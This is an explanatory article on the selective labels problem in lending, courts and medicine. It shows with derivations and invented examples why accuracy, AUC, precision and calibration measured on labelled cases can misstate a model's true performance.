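# Why accuracy, calibration and sharpness fail to reveal selectively observed training labels

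## Outcomes that are recorded for only some cases

A lender finds out whether a person repays a loan only if it grants the loan. It keeps the applications of people it rejects, but never learns which of them would have repaid. If the lender later trains a statistical model to predict repayment, it trains the model on accepted applicants but uses it to judge everyone who applies. This is selective labelling, in which an earlier decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. It affects how the model is checked as well as how it is trained, because the lender can compare predictions with outcomes only for the people it accepted.

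Cases without a recorded outcome can outnumber those with one. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000. Of those 4,000 borrowers, 169 defaulted, about 4%. There is no default rate for the other 5,780 applicants.

Court records also lack outcomes for some cases. A judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial, and only a released defendant can fail to return for the hearing. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) used this example when it gave the problem its current name. *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems* (Chien, Roberts and Ustun, 2023) describes an example in hiring, where companies use models to screen résumés and never observe the job performance of applicants who don't get an interview.

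Medicine has the longest experience with the problem, since the tests that settle a diagnosis are often expensive or invasive. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, study acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart muscle. Doctors can confirm it only by invasive testing, which they do only on patients they select. An earlier test result can strongly influence that choice. In a study described by Alonzo (2014) in *Verification Bias*, 487 patients who came to an emergency room with chest pain had an ultrasound stress test of the heart. Only 78 of them went on to angiography, the X-ray examination of the coronary arteries that settles the diagnosis. Angiography was done on 62.5% of the patients with a positive stress test and 6.9% of those with a negative one.

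Checks on AI output can have the same gap. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that answers cardiology questions while an automatic verifier marks some of its claims as refuted. Experts audited the flagged questions and confirmed 59 hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported statements. The audit could not find errors in claims that had passed the verifier, so experts had to look for those in a separate probe. Content moderation has the same difficulty. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) observes that measuring the share of violating posts a platform catches requires finding violations among the posts it left up.

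### Features, labels and the selection marker

A case's features, written X, are the facts recorded about it before its outcome is known. For a loan applicant, they might be income, existing debts and credit history. The label, Y, is the outcome the model is meant to predict. Here, Y = 1 if the borrower repays and Y = 0 if the borrower defaults. The model uses the features to compute a prediction, in this case a probability of repayment. The lender then makes a decision by comparing that probability with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.6, the lender grants a loan to an applicant with a predicted probability of 0.65 and refuses one with 0.55.

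We write S = 1 for each labelled case in the population and S = 0 for each unlabelled one. Every case has features and a prediction, but only cases with S = 1 have a label.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the simplest arrangement, in which a single model's scores determine which outcomes become visible. The lender grants a loan if the applicant's score reaches the threshold, and sees the outcome only if it grants the loan. Often, though, the decisions in the records came from a source other than the new model, such as a judge, a doctor or the lender's scoring model from last year.

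Training only on labelled cases changes what a model estimates. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes this using two probabilities. The lender wants P(Y = 1 | X), the probability that an applicant with features X repays. The records support an estimate of P(Y = 1 | X, S = 1), the probability that an accepted applicant with those features repays. Whether the two are equal depends on how the labels came to be missing.

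### Three kinds of missingness

Statisticians distinguish three possibilities, and Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, work through them for credit.

Labels are **missing completely at random** when every case has the same chance of being labeled. A lender could achieve this by choosing applicants at random. Doing so routinely would be ruinous, and Kozodoi and colleagues set the possibility aside for ordinary lending, but a lender can do it for a small batch of loans as an experiment. The applicants accepted this way are an unbiased sample of all applicants.

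Under **selection on recorded features**, the chance of a label depends on the features, but among applicants with the same features it does not depend on the outcome. Textbooks call this "missing at random", which misleads most people at first because the decision may involve no chance at all. Suppose a lender always follows one scorecard that uses only the recorded features. Two applicants with identical entries get the same decision, even if one would have repaid and the other defaulted.

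Under a strict rule of this sort, applicants below the cut-off have no chance of receiving a label, so the records hold no outcomes for them and any prediction the model makes about them is extrapolation. De-Arteaga and colleagues think such gaps are common wherever people make the decisions, because experts agree about the clearest cases. In their example from New Hampshire, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial.

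**Selection is tied to the outcome** when, among applicants with the same features, the chance of a label still depends on the outcome. Textbooks call this "missing not at random". The lender decides before the outcome exists, but the decision can depend on information that bears on repayment and is absent from the features. Kozodoi and colleagues give the example of applicants with a County Court Judgment, a British court order over an unpaid debt. Staff may refuse these applicants by hand even though the scorecard passed them. If the model's features leave out court judgments, accepted applicants will tend to be better risks than refused applicants with the same features.

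The kind of missingness therefore depends on the analyst's records as well as the lender's decisions. If a privacy rule forces a lender to delete a feature that its old scorecard used, selection on recorded features can become selection tied to the outcome, even though the past decisions are unchanged. How to classify the German bank's selection is debatable. *The price of a weak shadow variable* classes it as tied to the outcome by construction, because the bank declined the applicants it judged most likely to default. That reason is not enough under the definition above. The bank judged applicants on a scorecard of 13 characteristics, so if an analyst has all 13 and nothing else influenced the decisions, the selection is on recorded features, even though the bank was trying to avoid defaulters.

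### Censoring and abstention

Two neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with selective labelling, partly because the vocabulary overlaps.

"Censoring" is a term from survival analysis, the statistical study of the time until an event such as death. It means that observation of a case ends before its outcome occurs. Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, describe a model that predicts from hospital records whether a patient will die within a year. A patient with no later visits may have died, or may be alive and living in another city. The label stays unknown unless someone links the records to an outside source such as a death index. Censoring also occurs in lending when a borrower pays off a loan early, because the lender never learns whether the payments would have continued to the end of the term.

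Chien and colleagues use "censor" in a different sense. For them, a system censors a group when it predicts a bad outcome for everyone with certain features, and keeps doing so each time it is retrained, so it never gets any labels from that group to correct the prediction. Their main example is a person without a credit history. The model rejects the loan application because there is no history, and without a loan the person cannot build one. They say this affects about 26 million consumers in the United States. They do not assume that the model is wrong about these people. Most of them might default, but no loans are made that would show whether they do.

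A footnote in their paper links this usage to survival analysis, but the two senses differ in practice. If a patient disappears from a study after five months, the researchers still know that the patient survived at least that long. A lender that always rejects a group observes no outcomes for that group until somebody changes the rule.

Selective classification is a technique in which a model produces no prediction for some cases. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) illustrates it with a model that uses a CT scan to estimate a patient's risk of lung cancer within six years. A second function withholds the estimate when it looks unreliable, but the hospital can still record whether the patient develops cancer. Under selective labelling, the prediction is available but the outcome is missing.

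The contrast with abstention is sharpest when a model's own advice removes the labels. Corbin and colleagues consider software that advises doctors not to order a laboratory test because the result is predictable. If doctors comply, the missing labels are those for the model's most confident predictions, whereas an abstaining model typically withholds its least confident ones.

### A problem with several names

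Researchers in different fields discovered and named the problem independently. In diagnostic testing, Ransohoff and Feinstein wrote about "work-up bias" in 1978, and Begg and Greenes about "verification bias" in 1983. Alonzo gives the example of a prostate cancer study that recommended a biopsy, the definitive test, only to men with a blood marker above 4.0 nanograms per millilitre or an abnormal physical examination. A man with cancer but a low marker and a normal examination would usually not have a biopsy, so an analysis of only the biopsied men would not count his cancer among those the marker missed. Begg and Greenes also worked out a correction, which is valid if the choice of whom to verify depends only on recorded data.

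*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, of which 26% had verification bias that the investigators did not recognise. Another review, by Reid, Lachs and Feinstein, found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. These figures are old, and reporting can be better now. *Diagnostic Indications and Endoscopic Correlates of Fecal Occult Blood Testing*, a recent hospital study of a stool test for hidden blood, reports that 71% of patients with a positive test had an endoscopy, compared with 29% of those with a negative test, and applies the Begg and Greenes correction for verification bias.

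Credit analysts developed "reject inference", which tries to work out how rejected applicants would have behaved. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) reviewed the existing methods sceptically, starting from the observation that the true status of rejected applicants "will never be known". One class of these methods extrapolates a model of accepted applicants to the rejected ones. In 1979 the economist James Heckman had published a two-stage method for non-random samples in general, which models the selection and the outcome together. Credit researchers later borrowed it.

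Machine-learning researchers have called this the selective labels problem since 2017, when Lakkaraju and colleagues described it and proposed a way to evaluate models that uses differences between human decision-makers. Their paper also dealt with decision-makers who act on information missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. Later work has connected these lines of research. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) treats reject inference as analogous to the selective labels problem, and Schubert and colleagues cite the 1978 and 1983 papers alongside the 2017 one. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes the core difficulty, which is that the data for evaluating a new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

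### Accuracy, AUC, calibration and sharpness

Four measures of a model's performance recur in this literature.

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the decision set by the threshold matches the label. A model that sorts 85 of 100 applicants correctly into repayers and defaulters has an accuracy of 85%.

AUC, also written AUROC, measures how well a model ranks cases, without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. If a repayer has a prediction of 0.8 and a defaulter 0.6, the model has ranked that pair correctly.

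A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For example, of the applicants to whom it gives a 0.7 probability of repaying, 70% repay. A calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Fisch and colleagues note that a model that predicts the population average for everyone is also calibrated, but it cannot distinguish one applicant from another.

Sharpness describes how concentrated the predictions are. The version used here is the average variance the model itself predicts, so a lower value means a sharper model. A model is least sharp when it gives every applicant 0.5, and very sharp when it gives each applicant either 0.02 or 0.98.

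A measure's observed score is its value on the labelled cases, and its true score is its value on the whole population. Computing the true score directly for accuracy, AUC or calibration requires the outcomes of the unlabelled cases, which the lender does not have.

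## How selection separates the labelled cases from the whole population

A short derivation relates the repayment rate among accepted applicants to the rate among all applicants and isolates the part missing from the lender's records.

### From the labelled rate to the true rate

Take all the applicants who share one set of features, x. Some are labelled and the rest are not, so their overall repayment rate is the average of the rates in the two parts, weighted by size:

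P(Y = 1 | x) = P(S = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 0)

This is the law of total probability, and it holds however the lender made its choices. Since every applicant is either labelled or unlabelled, P(S = 1 | x) equals 1 − P(S = 0 | x). Substituting that and collecting the terms gives:

P(Y = 1 | x) = P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1) + P(S = 0 | x) × [P(Y = 1 | x, S = 0) − P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1)]

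The left-hand side is what the lender wants to know, and the first term on the right is what it can estimate from its labelled records. The gap between them, after the plus sign, is the share of these applicants who are unlabelled multiplied by the difference in repayment rates between unlabelled and labelled applicants with the same features. "The bracket" refers to that difference, which is in square brackets.

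Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) write the relation in this form in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* and apply it to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. Delord (2026) uses the same weighted average in *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability* for a related problem, in which a hospital measures one of the model's features, such as blood lactate, only in patients the doctors are worried about.

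The lender can count the applicants who have no label. They made up 59% of all applicants to the German bank described earlier, and the unlabelled share can be far higher in other settings. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, report that by 6 April 2020 about 0.5% of people in Illinois, 1.7% in New York and 1.2% in Italy had taken a coronavirus test. More than 98% of each population was untested, so the true infection rate depended almost entirely on people who had no result.

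The bracket is harder to calculate because the records contain the labelled rate but not the rate among unlabelled people. It is also unclear what that second rate means, since an untested patient either has the disease or doesn't, whereas a rejected applicant never has a loan to repay. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the problem, one in which the label exists but is hidden and one in which it exists only if the person is accepted. In the second version, the identity makes sense only if Y means what would happen if the lender granted the loan, which is how Rambachan and colleagues define it.

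The identity also requires that some people with features x are labelled, because otherwise the first term on the right is undefined. Rambachan and colleagues assume this is always true, which excludes applicants below a strict cut-off.

### When the bracket is zero

Selection on recorded features makes the bracket zero, so the labelled rate is right whatever share of these applicants the lender turned away, whether 5% or 95%. Delord similarly notes that selecting patients on features already in the model, however strongly, changes which patients end up in the data but not their risk given those features.

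A non-zero bracket means that selection is tied to the outcome. Schubert and colleagues point out that doctors who order a cardiac test, for instance, often know things about the patient that the model's input lacks. In lending, a less obvious source of such information is the applicant. An applicant becomes a borrower only if the bank approves the loan and the applicant accepts the terms. Rambachan and colleagues note that applicants probably decide whether to accept partly on private information about their own circumstances.

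The sign of the bracket depends on who gets selected. If loan officers use unrecorded information to reject bad risks, the unlabelled applicants repay less often than the labelled ones and the bracket is negative. It was probably negative for coronavirus infection in early 2020 too, because tests went mainly to people with symptoms or a known contact. The bracket can also be positive. For example, a bank might offer some applicants expensive loans, and those with good prospects might turn them down. The people who signed would then be worse risks than those who declined.

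Collecting more data of the same kind does not shrink the gap between the labelled cases and the whole population. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, consider decisions that depend on both recorded and unrecorded features. As the sample grows, the model's error rate on labelled cases approaches the error rate among people like those already selected. A lender with ten million loans on file would know that rate very precisely but could still be wrong about the rate among all its applicants.

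### The 1,000-applicant example

In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications. Of the 850 applicants in group A, 500 are in an upper band that repays at a rate of 90%, and 350 are in a lower band that repays at 40%. The lender granted loans to all 850, so it has a record of every outcome in group A.

Group B has 150 applicants. Only 30 have a label, and 6 of those 30 repaid. Of the other 120, 84 would have repaid if they had borrowed. The lender cannot know this last number, which is available here only because the example is invented.

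| Applicants | Number | Labelled | Repaid, among labelled | Would have repaid, among unlabelled | Model's prediction | True repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, upper band | 500 | 500 | 450 | none unlabelled | 0.9 | 90% |
| Group A, lower band | 350 | 350 | 140 | none unlabelled | 0.4 | 40% |
| Group B | 150 | 30 | 6 | 84 of 120 | 0.2 | 60% |

The model's only features are the group and, within group A, the band. The best it can do with the labelled cases is to predict the repayment rates in each row, which are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2. The first two predictions are correct. In group B, 6 + 84 = 90 of the 150 applicants would repay, a rate of 0.6, so the model's prediction of 0.2 is a third of the true rate.

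The identity accounts for the whole difference between the labelled and true repayment rates. In group B, the unlabelled share is 120/150 = 0.8. The unlabelled applicants would repay at a rate of 84/120 = 0.7 and the labelled ones repaid at 0.2, so the term in brackets is 0.5. The true rate is therefore 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6.

The error also makes the model rank group B below the lower band of group A, although group B's members are better risks. The mistake doesn't show in the 880 labelled cases, because four out of five labelled members of group B did default.

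### A different mix of features

Selection has a second effect, which people often confuse with the first. It can give the labelled cases a different mix of features from the whole population, even when the bracket is zero everywhere. Machine-learning researchers call this covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features changes while the probability of the outcome given the features stays the same.

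Suppose a different lender has 100 applicants with a 95% probability of repaying and 100 with a 50% probability. It accepts everyone in the first group and a random 20 from the second. A model trained on these loans predicts 0.95 for the first group and 0.5 for the second, which are the correct probabilities. With a threshold of 0.6, the model's decisions match the outcome, on average, for 95 applicants in the first group and half of those in the second. It is therefore correct on 105 of the 120 labelled cases, or 87.5%, but on only 145 of all 200 applicants, or 72.5%. Accuracy is 15 points lower on the whole population because the labelled cases include a smaller share of the applicants whose outcomes are hard to predict.

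Van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves that if a model predicts the correct probability for every combination of features, it stays calibrated when only the mix of those combinations changes, as long as the new population has none that the old one lacked. Its AUC can still change. In his simulation, a model trained to predict future outcomes in a low-risk screening clinic stayed calibrated in a general practice and a hospital, where the mix of patients was different, but its AUC changed.

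He also looked for the pattern in 1,170 published validations of 342 heart-disease models. His theory predicts that AUC varies more for models that forecast future illness than for models that diagnose present illness. In forecasting, the mix of patient features shifts, while in diagnosis he takes the shift to be in how common the illness is. The variance was about eight times as large for the forecasting models. This is weak evidence, since only 11 of the 342 models were diagnostic and the review had no usable data on calibration.

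A lender can see a change in mix because it has the features of everyone who applied. If it selected on income and credit history, accepted and rejected applicants will differ in both, but Delord warns that this difference is evidence of selection, not of a non-zero bracket. Conversely, Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, point out that hidden labels can make the relationship between features and outcome appear to have changed when only the choice of whose outcomes to record has changed.

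They study a clinical tool that is developed on selectively tested patients and then moved to a new hospital. One of their formulas for the tool's expected error gives each labelled patient two weights. The first reflects how much more common the patient's features are at the new hospital, and the second is one divided by the patient's chance of having been tested. Both weights depend only on recorded features, so the method has to assume that the bracketed term is zero.

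In the 1,000-applicant example, the two effects act in opposite directions, so correcting for the mix alone makes the estimate less accurate. Group B is 15% of the applicants but only 3.4% of the labelled cases. Of the 880 labelled applicants, 596 repaid, which is 67.7%. If a lender counts group B at its full size but keeps its recorded repayment rate of 20%, it estimates 450 + 140 + 30 = 620 repayments per 1,000 applicants, or 62%. The true figure is 680, or 68%. The uncorrected estimate was close only because the mix raised it by 5.7 points and the bracket lowered it by 6.0.

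### Missing outcomes recorded as negative

So far the lender has left out unlabelled cases. Hospital datasets often keep them and count them as negative, so a patient with no test result is recorded as not having the disease. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* observes that such a label may reflect a lack of testing rather than a lack of disease.

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, gave a formal account of the practice, which was already common in models that predict sepsis and other conditions from laboratory results. They call it "disparate censorship" when some groups get tested less than others, which adds yet another meaning to the word "censor". In their notation the recorded label is the true label multiplied by a testing marker that is 1 for tested patients and 0 for everyone else. If the test never misses a case, the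 rate in the records is:

P(recorded as positive | x) = P(S = 1 | x) × P(Y = 1 | x, S = 1)

In group B, that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The lender would record 6 repayments among 150 applicants and train its model to predict 4%, although the true rate is 60%. The 4% figure would be correct only if all 120 unlabelled applicants would have defaulted.

If the lender counts unlabelled cases as negative, its estimate is too low whenever any of them is really positive, even if the bracket is zero. Leaving them out can make the estimate too high or too low, but the estimate is right if the bracket is zero. Suppose 10% of men and 10% of women have a disease, and a hospital tests 80% of the men and 40% of the women, chosen at random. If it counts untested people as negative, its records will show a rate of 8% for men and 4% for women. A model trained on those records would estimate women's risk as half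 of men's.

Chang and Wiens address this kind of case, citing evidence that doctors test and diagnose women too rarely for cardiovascular disease. They warn that a model trained on the resulting labels could recommend testing for women less often than for men. Their method replaces the zeros assigned to untested patients with estimated probabilities, but they acknowledge that it provides no information about kinds of patient whom doctors never test.

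*Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models* (2026) gives some idea of the size of the problem by comparing the number of cases that occurred with the number a model predicted. In a simulated group where the illness was underdiagnosed, the ratio was 1.34 for a model trained without correction, so 34% more cases occurred than it predicted. Correcting for delayed diagnosis lowered the ratio to 1.02. In a study of real patients, the ratio fell from 1.55 to 1.01. The simulation is more reliable evidence because the researchers know which simulated patients are ill.

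*The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026) checks the diagnoses in patients' records against blood measurements. It compares two models that each choose 10% of participants for diabetes testing, one trained on recorded diagnoses and the other on measured blood sugar. Among non-white participants whose diabetes was missing from the records, the first model found 32% and the second found 89%. Among white participants there was no difference. But the second model also sent 74% of the non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis for testing, compared with 26% for the first, and only about 3% of those selected by either model had diabetes.

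Undercounting also distorts any figure calculated from the count. On 3 March 2020 the head of the World Health Organization said that about 3.4% of reported COVID-19 cases had died. Manski and Molinari point out that the denominator left out infected people without a positive test, so if the death count was accurate, the true fatality rate was at most 3.4%. In Italy a month later, deaths came to 12.5% of confirmed infections. Under fairly weak assumptions about the untested, Manski and Molinari calculated that the rate among all infected people was no more than 8.6%.

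### When a model's decisions choose its next labels

In the calculations above, selection happened before the model was deployed. Once a lender uses a model, the model's decisions determine which outcomes are observed. Suppose the lender in the 1,000-applicant example adopts its new model with a threshold of 0.5. It will lend only to the upper band of group A. Group B's true rate is 60%, which is above the threshold, but the model predicts 0.2. Nobody in group B gets a loan, so no new outcome can correct the prediction.

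*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* extends the threshold rule described earlier by having the lender train each new model on the outcomes that the last model's decisions revealed. The paper uses a small example to show that retraining on accepted cases can be unsafe.

Applicants in the counterexample have one feature, x, which equals 1 for 10% of them and −1 for the other 90%. Every applicant would repay. The model has one parameter, θ, which ranges from 0 to an upper limit B. It predicts a repayment probability of 1/(1 + e^(−θx)), so a larger θ raises the prediction for applicants with x = 1 and lowers it for those with x = −1. The lender accepts anyone whose predicted probability is at least one half.

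The lender fits the model by minimising cross-entropy loss, which here is the average of −log(predicted probability of repaying), since everyone repays. The paper leaves B open, and the numbers below use B = 2.

| θ | Prediction for x = 1 | Prediction for x = −1 | Loss on applicants with x = 1 | Loss on all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 1.21 |
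| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 1.93 |

If the lender starts at θ = 1, it accepts only applicants with x = 1. They all repay, so raising θ reduces the loss on them, and retraining moves θ to its maximum of 2. The loss the lender can observe falls from 0.31 to 0.13, while the loss over all applicants rises from 1.21 to 1.93. The permitted value that minimizes the loss over all applicants is θ = 0, the bottom of the range.

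The paper's formal claim is that after a single round of retraining, the model fitted to accepted cases can be as far from the model fitted to everyone as the permitted range allows. Further rounds don't help in this example, because a lender at θ = 2 still accepts the same 10% of applicants. The starting value must be above 0, because at exactly 0 every prediction is one half, so the lender accepts everybody and learns from the full population.

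The bracket does not contribute to this failure, because the lender selects on x alone, which is a recorded feature, and every applicant repays whatever their x. Kozodoi and colleagues say that logistic regression needs no correction under that kind of selection. This is compatible with the counterexample, which also uses logistic regression, because the usual advice is for models that can match the true probabilities. This model cannot, since its single parameter always moves the two predictions in opposite directions. With a constant term, the model could raise both predictions together, but no accepted case would show how high the prediction for x = −1 should be.

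## How accuracy and ranking scores move under different kinds of selection

Before using its new model, the lender in the 1,000-applicant example would check it on the 880 applicants whose outcomes it knows. At a threshold of 0.5, the model approves the upper band of group A and rejects everyone else. Among the labelled cases, it correctly approves 450 repayers in the upper band and correctly rejects 210 defaulters in the lower band and 24 defaulters in group B. That is 684 correct decisions out of 880, an observed accuracy of 77.7%.

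Group A's counts are the same in the whole population, because every member has a label. Group B contains 60 people who would default and 90 who would repay. The model rejects all 150, which is correct only for the 60 who would default, so its true accuracy is (450 + 210 + 60)/1,000, or 72.0%. The observed figure is 5.7 points too high, and the lender would see nothing odd about it.

No model with these features could reach 77.7% accuracy on all the applicants. A model that used group B's true repayment rate of 60% would approve the whole group and make 90 correct predictions instead of 60, which would raise overall accuracy to 75.0%.

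### Counting pairs for the AUC

The AUC compares every repayer with every defaulter. The 880 labelled cases contain 596 repayers and 284 defaulters, which makes 169,264 pairs. The 450 repayers in the upper band rank above the 234 defaulters in the lower band and group B, which gives 105,300 correctly ordered pairs. The 140 repayers in the lower band rank above the 24 labelled defaulters in group B, which adds 3,360. Pairs from the same row of the original table are ties because the model gives both people the same prediction.

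| Pairs of one repayer and one defaulter | Labelled cases | Whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Repayer has the higher prediction | 108,660 | 129,900 |
| Tie | 52,044 | 57,300 |
| Defaulter has the higher prediction | 8,560 | 30,400 |
| All pairs | 169,264 | 217,600 |
| AUC, counting ties as half | 0.796 | 0.729 |

Most of the damage comes from pairs ranked in the wrong order. The model ranks group B last, so each of the 90 people in group B who would repay ranks below all 260 defaulters in group A. That makes 23,400 wrongly ordered pairs in the whole population. Only 6 of those 90 people have labels, so the lender's own check includes only 1,560 of these pairs.

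Selection affects other common measures differently. Sensitivity, here the share of repayers the model approves, is 75.5% among labelled cases and 66.2% among all applicants, so the lender overestimates it. Specificity, the share of defaulters the model rejects, is 82.4% among labelled cases and 84.4% among all applicants, so the lender slightly underestimates it. Precision, the share of approved applicants who repay, is 90% in both populations because the model approves only the upper band, where every applicant has a label. A lender that cared only about defaults among the loans it makes would therefore measure them correctly while still turning away 90 people who would have repaid.

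### One model under five selection rules

In that example the model learned from the selected labels, so its errors are mixed with the errors of the check. Corbin and colleagues separated the two in a simulation of 10,000 cases. Their model was perfectly specified, meaning its form matched how the simulation generated outcomes. They kept the model fixed and changed only the rule that decided which cases had labels.

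The comparison covered five selection rules. One selected cases at random. Two selected cases by their features. Of these, one favoured hard cases, which are about equally likely to be positive or negative, and the other favoured easy cases, whose outcomes the features almost determine. The last two selected cases by the outcome itself, one favouring negative cases and the other positive cases.

On the full 10,000 cases, the model's AUROC was 0.84. Random selection changed none of the measures. When the labelled cases were mostly hard, the same model appeared to have an AUROC of 0.68, and when they were mostly easy, 0.91. An evaluator who saw only those last two figures would probably conclude that two hospitals had bought different models, one poor and one excellent.

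Selection by outcome left the AUROC at 0.84, but precision (positive predictive value) fell to 0.61 when positive cases were under-represented and rose to 0.86 when they were over-represented. Calibration plots, which compare predicted probabilities with recorded frequencies, were also misleading, although they had been accurate under both kinds of selection by features, where the AUROC was misleading.

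### What each measure holds fixed

A much smaller invented population shows why the measures split in this way. It has 400 cases, 100 at each of four probabilities of a positive outcome (0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9). The model predicts exactly those probabilities, and the threshold is 0.5. The last column gives the corresponding AUROC from the simulation. The rows show the same kinds of effect as the simulation, but the sizes differ because an all-or-nothing rule is cruder than most real selection.

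| Who has a label | Accuracy | Precision | AUC | Calibration | AUROC in Corbin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 75% | 75% | 0.825 | right | 0.84 |
| Only cases at 0.4 and 0.6 (hard) | 60% | 60% | 0.600 | right | 0.68 |
| Only cases at 0.1 and 0.9 (easy) | 90% | 90% | 0.900 | right | 0.91 |
| All negatives, a random half of positives | 75% | 60% | 0.825 | wrong | 0.84 |
| All positives, a random half of negatives | 75% | 86% | 0.825 | wrong | 0.84 |

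When selection depends only on the outcome, sensitivity, specificity and AUC don't change. Sensitivity is calculated only from the positive cases, and specificity only from the negative cases. If a rule discards half the negatives at random, the remaining negatives have the same spread of predictions as before, so the model still classifies the same fraction of them as negative. The AUC compares randomly drawn positives with randomly drawn negatives, so it stays the same too. Van Amsterdam proves that the AUC, and the sensitivity and specificity at every threshold, are equal in any two settings that differ only in how common the outcome is.

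Precision mixes the two sides. Write π for the share of positives among the labelled cases. Then:

precision = π × sensitivity / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × (1 − specificity)]

With sensitivity and specificity both at 0.75, precision is 0.75 when half the cases are positive, 0.60 when a third are, and 0.86 when two thirds are. The simulation produced almost exactly the last two values, which suggests that its rules made one outcome about twice as likely to be labeled as the other.

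Accuracy is π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity, where π is the share of cases that are positive. It held steady in the outcome scenarios only because the model's sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal, so changing π made no difference. For a model with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, accuracy is 75% when half the cases are positive and 80% when two thirds are.

For calibration, suppose the chance of a label depends only on the outcome, and let r be the chance for a positive case divided by the chance for a negative one. By Bayes' rule, among cases with any given prediction:

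odds of a positive outcome among labelled cases = r × odds among all cases

If positives are twice as likely as negatives to have labels, r is 2. When the model correctly predicts a probability of 0.6, the true odds are 1.5, but the odds among labelled cases are 3, which gives a recorded frequency of 75%. At a prediction of 0.1, the recorded frequency is 18%. The whole calibration plot sits above the diagonal, and an analyst who trusted it would adjust a model that was already well calibrated.

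Selection by features changes only the mix of cases, so a model that gives the right probability for every combination of features stays calibrated. But its AUC depends on the mix. Ranking is easy when most labelled cases have true probabilities near 0 or 1, but no ranking can do well when most are near 0.5, because chance decides many of the outcomes.

The protection for calibration is limited, because a model can be calibrated on average and still be wrong about particular people. For example, a model might predict 0.7 for two equally sized groups with true rates of 90% and 50%. It is calibrated overall, since 70% of these people have the outcome. If only the first group has labels, the observed rate is 90% and the model's predictions seem far too low. Van Amsterdam raises the same caveat about models whose errors depend on the features.

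The AUC is calculated from sensitivity and specificity, and reviews of diagnostic tests find that both vary with how common a disease is, which doctors call the spectrum effect. This is probably because a specialist hospital sees more advanced cases as well as more cases, so its positives differ from those elsewhere. Selecting purely by outcome is an idealisation for lenders too, since a lender decides before anyone has repaid or defaulted.

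Lenders usually face a mixture. In the 1,000-applicant example, every member of group A has a label, but in group B only 6 of the 90 would-be repayers and 24 of the 60 would-be defaulters have one. For group B, r is therefore (6/90)/(24/60), or one sixth. The true odds of repayment are 1.5, so the recorded odds are 0.25, which corresponds to a repayment rate of 20%. A correct model predicting 0.6 for group B would look badly miscalibrated on the lender's records, while the model trained on those records predicts 0.2 and matches them.

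Even precision can fail to reveal selection. It did not change at all for the lender, although it changed in all four of the non-random scenarios, as did the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Those changes were measured against a true score that the simulation supplied. Someone with only the labelled cases sees a precision of 0.86 and has nothing to compare it with. Similar scores across two samples aren't much reassurance either. Van Amsterdam shows that changes in the mix of features can raise the AUC in one part of the population and lower it in another, so that the two effects cancel.

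### Labels that disappear because the model works

The software mentioned earlier that advises doctors against predictable laboratory tests is a practical example of the scenario with mostly hard labels. Corbin and colleagues trained three such models, evaluated each on 10,000 test cases, and then removed the results of the flagged tests, as if doctors had followed the advice.

With these easy cases gone, the AUROC on the tests that doctors still ordered was up to 20% below the AUROC on all tests, even though the models had not deteriorated. Corbin and colleagues warn that a hospital monitoring its software in the usual way could see a steep fall in AUROC after launch and switch off a tool that still worked.

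The 400-case population behaves similarly. Suppose a positive outcome is an abnormal result, and doctors cancel the 100 tests that each have a 0.1 probability of being positive. The AUC on the other 300 is 0.739, about 10% below the true 0.825, even though only one of the two easy groups is missing.

Their remedy is to withhold some alerts at random. When the software withholds an alert, the doctor orders the test as usual, and the result provides a label for a confident prediction. Because the software chooses at random, its operators know the probability that each alert was withheld, so they can use inverse probability weighting to restore these cases to their proper share. In the simulation, this recovered the models' true performance. The drawback is that patients undergo some tests the software had predicted were unnecessary, which seems minor for a blood test but would be more serious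 for a biopsy.

*SmartAlert* (Liang, Amrollahi and colleagues, including Corbin and Chen, 2025) reports a randomised pilot of a real system of this type, which predicts stable blood counts and discourages repeat testing. The pilot covered 9,270 admissions in eight units at two Stanford-affiliated hospitals between August 2024 and March 2025. Patients had an average of 1.54 blood counts in the 52 hours after an alert, compared with 1.82 in the comparison arm, with no adverse effect on the safety outcomes.

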